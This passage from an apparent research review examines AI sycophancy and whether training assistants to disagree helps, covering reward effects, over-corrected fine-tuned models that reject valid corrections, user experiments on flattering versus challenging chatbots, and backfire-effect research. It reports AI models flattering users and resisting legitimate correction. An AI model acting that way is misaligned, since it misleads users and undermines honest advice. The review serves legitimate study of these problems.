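Developers can also train a model to disagree through the preference data described earlier, by giving higher scores to answers that object. The danger is that this rewards objections in general, including objections to users who are right. Suppose the assistant that objects to 80% of users who are wrong and 10% of those who are right is trained with a reward that gives every objecting answer one point more than every agreeing one. In the earlier formula for RLHF, a larger β means harder optimisation, and with β at 1 the odds of objecting rise by a factor of about 2.7 in both groups. The assistant then objects to 92% of users who are wrong and 23% of those who are right, and the share of its objections that are deserved falls from 84% to 72%. With β at 2, the odds rise to about 7.4 times their original level and the share falls to 59%.

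The assistant catches more mistakes, so a developer who tested it only on users who were wrong would see steady improvement. To avoid this problem, the developer has to base the reward on whether the objection is sound, and raters would need to judge that separately from how firm the answer feels.

Developers could also reward the wrong thing by training against a flawed measure of sycophancy. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite Reddit comments to be more receptive, and 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. Participants preferred the rewrites, but the rewrites scored considerably higher than the originals on common measures of social sycophancy, including three from *ELEPHANT*. Training an assistant to score low on these measures might make it ruder without improving its judgement.

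### Fine-tuning and over-correction

A developer can also fine-tune a model on examples in which an assistant rejects users' false claims. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on three small open models in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. Before fine-tuning, the models answered truthfully only 7–12% of the time when users' questions contained errors. Fine-tuning raised this to 20–24%.

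The researchers then tested whether the models would still accept correction. They took 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly and had a simulated user tentatively suggest the right answer. The fine-tuned models accepted it in only 27.4% to 46.7% of cases, depending on the model. Such a model might well dismiss the worker's account when he mentions a delivery note that clears him. There is no comparable figure for the models before fine-tuning, so we do not know how much fine-tuning contributed to these low rates.

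The researchers' own method, SMART, did better. It rewards a model for reaching the correct answer and for each step of reasoning that reduces its uncertainty about that answer. The resulting models accepted 64.8–79.6% of valid corrections and also resisted false claims better than the fine-tuned ones. A model can therefore resist users' errors and still accept their corrections, at least on factual questions. But SMART needs a known correct answer to train on, and nobody can supply one for most quarrels.

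Fine-tuning also transferred poorly to other kinds of pressure. Beigi and colleagues took a Llama 2 model that had learned to reject false claims in questions and tested whether it would stand by a correct answer when the user objected. It was truthful 8.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the model without that training in the main experiment. The training seems to have taught it to resist a particular kind of wording without making it more independent.

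Anthropic found a similar problem in research on misbehaviour more generally. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models on cases like those in a particular test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Other training, such as practice in advising people on ethical dilemmas, carried over better. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update from Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither publication was about grievances, but an assistant trained to contradict users' opinions could easily pass a test of whether it contradicts them and still go along with a user who describes the same grievance differently.

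### What developers' rules ask for

The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI support warranted disagreement but do not set a quota for it. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, the company says it wants Claude to be helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". Under the constitution, Claude should avoid flattery and give honest opinions tactfully, though users can ask for blunt or harsh feedback. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude can argue a side at a user's request without lying. These rules allow labelled devil's advocacy, but an assistant would break them if it presented an assigned objection as its own view.

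The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models not to change their position merely to agree with the user. An earlier version, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, said that models should behave "more like a firm sounding board" than "a sponge that doles out praise". The sounding board comparison implies disagreement that depends on what the user says, rather than a fixed quota of disagreement.

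Such documents set out how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Spec "a north star" and introduces tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. OpenAI released GPT-5 after writing the rule about sounding boards, yet in *ELEPHANT* the model hardly ever challenged users' unsupported assumptions.

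## Experiments with agreeing, neutral and challenging assistants

Supporters of deliberate disagreement can cite several experiments in which people talked to an assistant that either took their side or opposed them. People who talked to the agreeing assistant usually came away more sure of themselves. But without a third group that talked to a neutral assistant, such an experiment can't show whether agreement does harm, challenge helps, or both.

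An experiment that compares only an agreeing assistant with a challenging one can't show whether agreement made people more certain, challenge made them less certain, or both. Suppose people rate from 1 to 7 how sure they are that they were right in a quarrel, and they average 5.5 after talking to the agreeing assistant and 4.5 after talking to the challenging one. If a third group talked to a neutral assistant and also averaged 4.5, agreement raised people's certainty and challenge had no effect. Developers could then solve the problem by making the assistant neutral. If the neutral group averaged 5.5, the whole difference came from the challenge.

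A group that uses no AI helps answer the separate question of whether people would do better without the assistant. An ordinary assistant could be worse than a neutral one and still better than none, because it also gives people information.

Lower certainty is an improvement only for people who were too certain, although researchers often treat any decrease as an improvement. If the supervisor really did frame the dismissed warehouse worker, an assistant that made everyone less sure of their case would make the worker less sure of something true.

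### Quarrels and a disapproving assistant

In a *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy and then ran three experiments on 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a quarrel, for instance over housework or with relatives. The forum's readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had said they were not. Participants read either a reply that took the writer's side or one that argued for the readers' verdict. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

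Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, among people who got the agreeing replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
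|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

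The differences were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's and are therefore harder for an assistant to persuade. Someone who has gone over a grievance for months might be even harder to persuade.

All three experiments compared an approving assistant with a disapproving one. For the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues' preprint describes hidden instructions for one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The other version had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described, which is a strong form of deliberate disagreement. The difference of 1.04 points could therefore come from approval raising people's certainty, disapproval lowering it, or both.

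Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They say participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval, which makes a neutral assistant hard to build. It is also unclear how many participants in the live conversations owed anyone an apology, since nobody outside the quarrel had judged who was at fault. Less willingness to apologise is not obviously a bad result for participants who had done nothing wrong.

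A warm style did not change either outcome, and neither did telling participants that a person had written the reply. But agreeing replies were also significantly less likely to mention how the other person might see things. An assistant could mention that perspective without telling users they were wrong, but the experiments did not test this separately.

A later experiment, with 1,099 participants, did compare an agreeing assistant with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the agreeing assistant did not blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Because blame is part of a grievance, this may be the most relevant finding for the proposal. It suggests that disapproval produced much of the difference in the *Science* experiments. However, those experiments measured different outcomes, and people can feel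 more in the right, or less inclined to apologise, without blaming anyone more. One conversation may also be too short for blame to build up.

### Three weeks of personal advice

The same team also ran five other experiments between January and April 2026. In the largest, they randomly assigned American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. Those with an assistant were to have 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

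All three assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o. Because language models tend to agree with users, the researchers made the neutral assistant in two steps. The model first wrote a reply with no instruction to take a side, and a second pass then removed any remaining validating language. The challenging assistant had the neutral assistant's instructions plus a hidden earlier exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning. It was milder than the disapproving assistant in the *Science* experiments because it was not told to find the user's conduct immoral.

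People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a small effect at d = 0.20), but they did not spend less time with others. The researchers' analysis links the lower satisfaction to how users seem to have compared the assistant with the people in their lives. The neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, with a gap of 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 in the sycophantic group.

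In one of the shorter experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant and then thought about raising it with someone they would normally ask. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about it enough. For someone with a grievance, this could matter more than a change of opinion, because a friend who never hears the complaint cannot notice that it is getting worse. This is only a possibility so far, since the experiment measured what people expected and the three-week trial found no withdrawal from other people.

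The trial also measured how certain people were of their perspectives. The sycophantic group was more certain than the challenging group, but not significantly more certain than the neutral group. The challenge therefore seems to account for most of the difference between the sycophantic and challenging groups, though the non-significant result does not rule out an effect of agreement. In another of the five experiments, with 391 participants, people said that a sycophantic assistant had given them more confidence and clarity about what to do than a neutral one had.

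Other results give less support to the fear that flattery quickly distorts how people see themselves. Three weeks of sycophantic conversations, compared with neutral ones, had no detectable effect on intellectual humility or on whether people thought themselves better than average. The study found weak evidence that people rated themselves more highly relative to people in their own lives (d = 0.11, p = 0.08).

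People felt less understood by the challenging assistant than by the sycophantic one and found it less helpful. They also felt less good after talking to it and were less inclined to act on its advice. Their general emotional well-being was no different. They did not drop out of the trial significantly more often, although a $10 bonus for finishing gave them a reason to stay.

The trial's planned comparisons were between the sycophantic group and each of the other groups, so it tested the effects of sycophancy. Its results don't establish that challenge helped anyone. To show that developers should add challenge, researchers would have to find that the challenging group did better than the neutral group on an outcome that matters.

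### Political opinions

Being challenged has a clearer effect on political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

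In the research described in Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants stated, for example, how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were. They then talked to a chatbot instructed to either validate or challenge their beliefs, or to one with no special instructions. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University say in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on attitudes in this research. If so, agreement and challenge pushed people in opposite directions from the ordinary result, which gives some support to both claims. However, an ordinary chatbot isn't neutral, since it already tends to side with its users.

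The one-sided presentation of facts affected how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation explained why people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots. A developer might therefore be able to keep an assistant's warmth and change only which facts it presents. Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots raised people's opinion of their own intelligence, empathy and other good qualities, but the three-week trial did not find this. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

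That perception was partly correct, because the researchers had set up the disagreeable chatbots to oppose whatever the participant believed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested something closer to warranted disagreement. They told an "objective" assistant to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They also told it not to be harsh or needlessly disagreeable. Two hundred people discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with this assistant, the same model without these instructions, or one of two sycophantic versions.

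The assistant's style made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions. People who talked to the objective assistant were more likely to lose some confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. With about 50 people for each style, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions. Its topics were also less bitterly disputed than abortion or guns. But as in the three-week trial, disagreement lowered people's confidence more readily than it changed anything else.

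### A chatbot from one's own side

An aggrieved person may take criticism differently when it comes from someone on their own side. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans, who each picked a political issue and wrote down their position. Each participant then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them.

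The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. People whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them became less polarised in their feelings than that group. The gap between their warmth towards the two parties, measured on scales from 0 to 100, averaged 47.5 points before the conversation and shrank by 3.1 points relative to the comparison group, mostly because they felt cooler towards their own party. They also came to see their party's supporters as further from their own position, which did not change.

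These Americans kept their opinions but felt less attached to their party, whereas the men in the Barcelona scanner experiment had moved towards what they believed their community thought. This might be because the men in Barcelona saw an average for a whole community, while a single chatbot is easier to dismiss as unrepresentative. A man whose friends favour violence might be safer if he felt less attached to them, but a lonely man who felt less attached to his group could lose the people who restrain him.

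Agreement from the other side reduced polarisation more than disagreement from one's own. It shrank the gap by 5.3 points, mainly because people felt warmer towards the opposing party. It had an effect among both Democrats and Republicans, while disagreement from one's own side had a clear effect only among Democrats and only on topics other than the economy. These breakdowns by party and topic were exploratory. When Kim and colleagues surveyed participants again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had gone, except that people whose own side had disagreed still saw their party as further from their position.

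The trial had no neutral chatbot and no group without a conversation, so it cannot show how much of each effect came from the friendly comparison group becoming more partisan. An assistant could not honestly copy the method, because it does not belong to a party or to anyone's community. Kim and colleagues say the chatbot's value in their work is as a way to study political contact, not as a way to deliver such conversations to the public.

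### Hearing the other side explained

A chatbot can present an opponent's view without arguing against the user. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) told chatbots to answer as typical supporters of the opposing party. The five studies had 3,960 participants, whose task was mostly to find out how the other side thinks.

In one study, Democrats who had talked for ten minutes with a chatbot speaking for Republicans about the environment rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 out of 100. Democrats who had instead debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, or played Space Invaders, rated it at 17. These comparison groups rule out the explanation that any pleasant conversation with an AI would have had the same effect.

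In another study, 1,069 participants had a short chat, then chose between spending three minutes talking to a real supporter of the other party and three minutes thinking about their own death. They had to do whichever they chose. Of those who had talked to the opposing party's chatbot about immigration, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

The increase in warmth mostly faded within a week. In a further study of Democrats, the chatbot raised warmth by 0.46 standard deviations immediately, but a week later the difference was 0.05 and no longer statistically significant. Combining that study with the earlier three-group one gives a small effect of 0.12 standard deviations after a week.

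Lira Luttges and colleagues found that these conversations differed from the ones about pets more in the information they gave than in their friendliness. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying green products, and the chatbot partly corrected them. The chatbot also underestimated Republican concern, putting it at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5 when real Republicans averaged 3.7, but it helped because the Democrats' guesses were further off.

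The dismissed worker's assistant could likewise explain how a warehouse supervisor might have come to suspect him. But while surveys can measure what Republicans think on average, the assistant has no comparable evidence of what this supervisor saw in the stock records. It would have to guess at his motives, and the worker may already know the supervisor better than the assistant does.

### Decisions with and without an assistant

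Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophancy in chatbots changes what people decide. Each of 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or made their decision without talking to a chatbot.

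The measure was the gap between the average choices of people whose initial leanings were opposite. Suppose, without a chatbot, people who lean towards generosity give a stranger an average of £50 out of £100 and people who lean the other way give £10. If the averages after a conversation are £45 and £15, the gap has narrowed from £40 to £30, and the conversation has drawn people away from their initial leanings.

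The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it was flattering on every task. Yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap narrowed significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in one. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one, and its effect was not detectably different from having no conversation. It was also much more flattering than the 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, so the result probably overstates the usual problem.

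They attribute this to the useful information the chatbot gave people along with the flattery. Someone who leans towards one option has probably already thought of the main reasons for it, and even a list that favours that option may include a new reason for the other. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made people more confident in their decisions while moving them away from their first inclination. This is another reason not to treat a rise in confidence as harm in itself.

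Applying the figure of 0.22 to someone with a bitter grievance would be a mistake. The participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, on tasks the experimenters set, while the worker has had months to build his case. A chatbot also has plenty of information about investments, but all it has about his warehouse is what he has typed, so he would get the same flattery with less information to offset it.

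### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from their different comparison groups. Agreement looks most harmful when compared with an assistant that condemns the user, less harmful when compared with a neutral one, and, on Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, not harmful when compared with no assistant. The studies also measure different outcomes. A flattering assistant could improve someone's investments and also make their friends seem less understanding.

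The political experiments are harder to reconcile. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots moderated people's attitudes, but Kim and colleagues' chatbots did not moderate the attitudes of participants from either party. Kim and colleagues' participants chose an issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position before the chat, which may have made them less willing to change it. If so, the proposal may not work well for people with a grievance, who also care about their issue and have usually stated their position many times.

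In several of these experiments, the information people received seems to have mattered more than whether the assistant opposed them. One-sided facts made political attitudes more extreme, information about opponents made people warmer towards them, and useful arguments may have outweighed a chatbot's flattery. An assistant might therefore help a good deal by mentioning what the user has left out. It could believe the worker and still tell him that he may be able to appeal, that there is probably a deadline, and that he can ask to see the stock records. None of the experiments compared an assistant that only adds missing considerations with one that also disagrees, so it is uncertain how much the disagreement itself helps.

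None of these experiments measured violence, threats or other aggressive acts. The outcomes closest to conduct were a letter to the other person in a quarrel, decisions about money and a choice to talk to a political opponent. The participants were mostly paid volunteers from online panels, and Cheng and colleagues sought low-stakes quarrels for the live conversations to avoid distressing anyone. Attacks are so rare that even a trial of 1,364 people who all had a bitter grievance would probably not include one attacker.

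### Which assistant people choose

In the last of the five experiments from early 2026, 500 people described a personal situation and briefly discussed it with each of three unlabelled assistants. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective.

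That last finding seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased. But the people who praised the challenging assistant's objectivity were the minority who had chosen it, and they were talking about their own lives rather than politics. People may be more willing to hear that they are neglecting their health than that they are wrong about abortion.

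Most of the other experiments also found that people dislike opposition. In the *Science* experiments, people rated agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and said they were more likely to return for similar questions. In Kim and colleagues' trial, satisfaction was 0.80 points lower on a 5-point scale when a chatbot from the user's own party disagreed, and 0.71 lower when one from the other party did. Satisfaction was only 0.28 lower when the other party's chatbot agreed. Disagreement seems to have bothered people more than the chatbot's party did.

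People appear to want only so much flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were if anything less willing to use it again. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in respect, trust or satisfaction between an ordinary assistant and two sycophantic versions. Their objective assistant scored lower than all the others on respect and satisfaction, and lower than the ordinary one on trust. These findings are consistent with the 54.6% result if ordinary assistants already agree with users about as much as most people like. The neutral assistant in that experiment lacked even the usual validating phrases, so it was colder than the products people are used to.

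A developer could offer challenge as an option, but most users would probably leave it off, and someone convinced that he has been wronged has little reason to turn it on. The alternative is to make every assistant more frank and accept that users will like it somewhat less. Naveed and Fain's tests suggest that users would get more accurate answers in return. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to factual questions, the objective assistant was accurate 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. But users would choose the ordinary assistant if the developer asked them which was more satisfying.

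## Whether contradiction strengthens the belief it attacks

If an assistant's challenge made users less sure of a mistaken grievance, their dislike of being challenged might be worth accepting. But people have long worried that contradiction makes such beliefs stronger. Suppose the dismissed warehouse worker thinks it 80% likely that his supervisor framed him, and his sister shows him stock records that suggest otherwise. If her contradicting him raises his estimate to 90%, her correction has had a backfire effect.

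Other bad outcomes are easy to confuse with this one. The worker might stay at 80%, in which case the correction failed. He might stay at 80% and stop answering his sister's calls because his feelings about her have changed, even though his belief hasn't. He might also feel reactance, which is anger at the sense that she is telling him what to think. Either feeling can accompany successful persuasion, so he could be furious with her even if his confidence dropped to 70%.

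A rise from 80% to 90% doesn't establish backfire either, since he may have been growing more certain anyway. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, use the term only when a correction leaves people believing the misconception more than they did before, or more than people who received no correction. They distinguish it from "belief regression", in which someone accepts a correction and later drifts back.

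### The Iraq experiment and its replications

Much of the worry comes from five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran on American undergraduates in 2005 and 2006 and published in 2010. *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes the best known of them. Students read a mock news article with a genuine quotation in which President Bush implied that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. Some versions added a correction from the Duelfer Report, an official American investigation, which found that Iraq had no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than those who did not.

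Nyhan (2021) points out in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that only two of the five experiments produced a backfire effect. Journalists nevertheless took the experiments to show that corrections generally backfire. When Nyhan and Reifler tested the Iraq correction a second time, it backfired only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. That result would matter a great deal here if it held up, because a person with a bitter grievance is also preoccupied with one issue.

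The backfire effect has not held up well. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) ran five experiments with more than 10,000 participants, correcting claims on 52 ideological issues that should have provoked backfire. None of the corrections backfired. Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on a further study, in which correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported. Nyhan now describes backfire effects as "extremely rare in practice".

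Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest that many of the original findings were measurement errors. Studies that measured a belief with a single question found backfire 37% of the time, compared with 8% for those that used several. Single questions tend to be noisy, and noise can look like backfire because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time.

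Suppose people rate a belief out of 100, the average is 50, and a correction lowers everyone's belief by 2.5 points. Consider the people who first answered 30. If people's first and second answers correlate at only 0.40, this group's second answers would average 42 without the correction and 39.5 with it. Their belief would seem to have risen by almost ten points, even though the correction lowered it. With a more reliable measure, where the correlation is 0.85, the apparent rise is only half a point. Researchers could detect this error with a comparison group that also starts at 30 but receives no correction, but many studies that measured beliefs before and after a correction had no such group.

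### A month of opposing tweets

One large field experiment is harder to dismiss. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed Americans who regularly used Twitter and offered some of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other political side. The researchers measured political views with ten questions, so one noisy question cannot explain the result.

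Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale (p = 0.008), even though only 57% of them accepted it. For the 53 who could answer every weekly question about the tweets, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

Bail and colleagues did not test corrections of factual errors, and they could not identify what caused the shift. Republicans may have reacted to the opposing arguments, to prominent figures they already disliked, or to seeing more politics. Later research also makes the result look less general. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 American election. The researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, and users saw more from the other side,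 but none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from opposing outlets made people less hostile to the other party. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found little sign that even very partisan news hardened people's views.

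The Twitter result is still a reason for caution about making an assistant disagree at a set rate. The retweeted messages arrived regardless of what the reader had said or done that day, and none of them addressed the reader's own reasons.

### Which part of an AI's argument works

A chatbot can address the reasons a particular person gives. In experiments published in *Science* in 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had an AI argue against it. Participants' belief fell unusually far for research of this kind, and the effect lasted at least two months.

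Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what produced the effect. Participants described their theory and their evidence for it, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, talked to the AI, and rated their confidence again. The analysis covered only people whose first rating was 50 or above, and the average first rating was about 81.

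| Experiment | What the AI did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First (1,290 people) | Argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| | The same, after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| | The same, in what participants were told was a debate | 11.9 |
| | Informed participants without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| | Argued in about half as many words | 13.8 |
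| | Argued without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second (903 people) | Argued against the theory with evidence | 14.6 |
| | Sent a single message tailored to the participant | 11.8 |
| | Discussed something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference, cutting the effect by about two-thirds. Comparisons in the first experiment could have missed differences of less than about six points, so announcing the aim or framing the exchange as a debate may still have had some effect. Everyone started in the upper half of the scale, so some of the apparent persuasion would have been regression to the mean, but the group that discussed something else shows that this part was small.

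Strong conviction weakened the effect of the arguments but did not prevent it. In the first experiment, when the AI used evidence, belief fell by an average of 8 points among participants who called their theory very or extremely important to how they saw the world. In the second experiment, the AI also reduced belief among people whose friends and relatives mostly shared the theory. Both groups resemble an aggrieved person more closely than someone with a passing opinion does.

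Some people may become more convinced even when belief falls on average. Of the 1,058 participants in the first experiment whose explanations the researchers analysed, 474 were no less convinced afterwards, and some of those were more convinced. Some increases will occur by chance when people answer a question twice. But an experiment of this size could not detect whether contradiction made one believer in a thousand more convinced, and those few people might matter more than the average when the concern is violence.

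### Whether it helps to hide the intention

If users knew that a company had trained its assistant to oppose them, they might discount what it said. Costello and colleagues found that telling participants the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly make it less persuasive, but a later experiment found that disclosure could. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when the researchers disclosed nothing and by 13.1 when they only labelled the chatbot as AI, but by 6.3 among people who had seen the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its aim.

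Those people argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier, and their opinions still moved towards the chatbot's position on average. The larger loss may have come from learning that a campaign had told the chatbot to hide its purpose, which is worse than hearing that it will try to persuade. An openly argumentative assistant might therefore lose some influence, but neither experiment suggests that openness would make it counterproductive.

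People may also resist an AI less than they resist other people. Researchers often explain backfire by supposing that contradicted people think up new arguments for their own side. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that some of them believed was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it, and they were more persuaded themselves. This advantage may not extend to entrenched beliefs. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment on conspiracy theories in which people's belief fell by similar amounts whether they thought their opponent was an AI or a human expert.

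### Eight weeks of quiet opposition

In most of these experiments, people had one conversation, entirely about the disputed belief. An assistant trained to disagree would be more like the one tested in the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

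The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. On average, eight weeks of opposition softened people's views very slightly rather than hardening them.

This does not show that openness caused the difference, because the open conversation also concentrated the arguments in one sitting. People probably do not discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, but someone with a grievance may bring it up every night. He would then hear many more objections than these participants did and have more chances to notice that the assistant always took the other side.

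Even a successful conversation may not change someone's mind for long. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again in September 2026 and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Nyhan gives a similar example. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who accepted that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 that share had returned to its earlier level.

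Conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 experiments stayed lower for at least two months, perhaps because the AI had addressed each person's own reasons for believing. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI left people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days. It found no sign that an AI could strengthen those views when told to, which conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' finding that sycophantic chatbots made people more certain.

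The Americans who doubted Obama's birthplace kept hearing the false claim after the correction. A worker who talks to an assistant once and then spends every evening with friends who share his anger is in a similar position. A single well-argued reply may help him through one bad night, but it would be unwise to count on the effect lasting for months.

### People who already support extremists

Few participants in these experiments are likely to have been close to violence. Research on counter-narratives, messages that dispute an extremist group's story, involves people closer to those the proposal is meant to reach. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS? Yes, but Not for Their Target Audience* (Bélanger et al., 2020) found that the messages made attitudes worse among the people most at risk of radicalisation.

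This is the most troubling result for the proposal, since an assistant that calmed most users but inflamed the few dangerous ones could do more harm than good. But the result comes from a subgroup, as did many earlier reports of backfire that failed to replicate. The study also used prepared messages, which cannot respond to a reader's particular reasons. Until someone repeats it with conversations, it makes sense to treat backfire among committed extremists as a real possibility, despite the reassuring results from the general public.

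In a broader systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, published in 2020, Carthy and colleagues examined experiments on counter-narratives. Counter-narratives had some effect on risk factors such as hostility towards other groups, but they did not clearly reduce people's intention to act violently.

In the Barcelona scanner experiment, invented statistics about their community made supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba less willing to fight, though no one disputed their cause. So even if contradiction rarely backfires, it may be a poor way to influence committed people, because other approaches could work better.

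### When the belief is a grievance

An AI can check the claims of a moon-landing conspiracy theory against a vast public record. The worker's grievance combines a claim about events with judgements about who is to blame, how badly he was hurt and what he may do about it, and contradiction affects each part differently.

The assistant has never seen the stock records, so if it insists that the supervisor was probably honest, it resembles the AI that argued without facts. That AI told people their theory was false, used stories and analogies, and usually acknowledged the feelings behind the belief, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. The assistant can do better where general knowledge helps, for instance by explaining how stock systems produce false shortages or what an employer must normally show before dismissing someone for theft.

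Good evidence may correct people's account of events without changing whom they blame. Nyhan describes studies in which people accepted a correction and then assigned responsibility in a way that suited their existing views. The worker might accept that a faulty scanner, not his supervisor, created the shortage, and then blame the supervisor for failing to check the scanner. His belief would be more accurate, and his new complaint might be fair, but his grievance would be just as strong.

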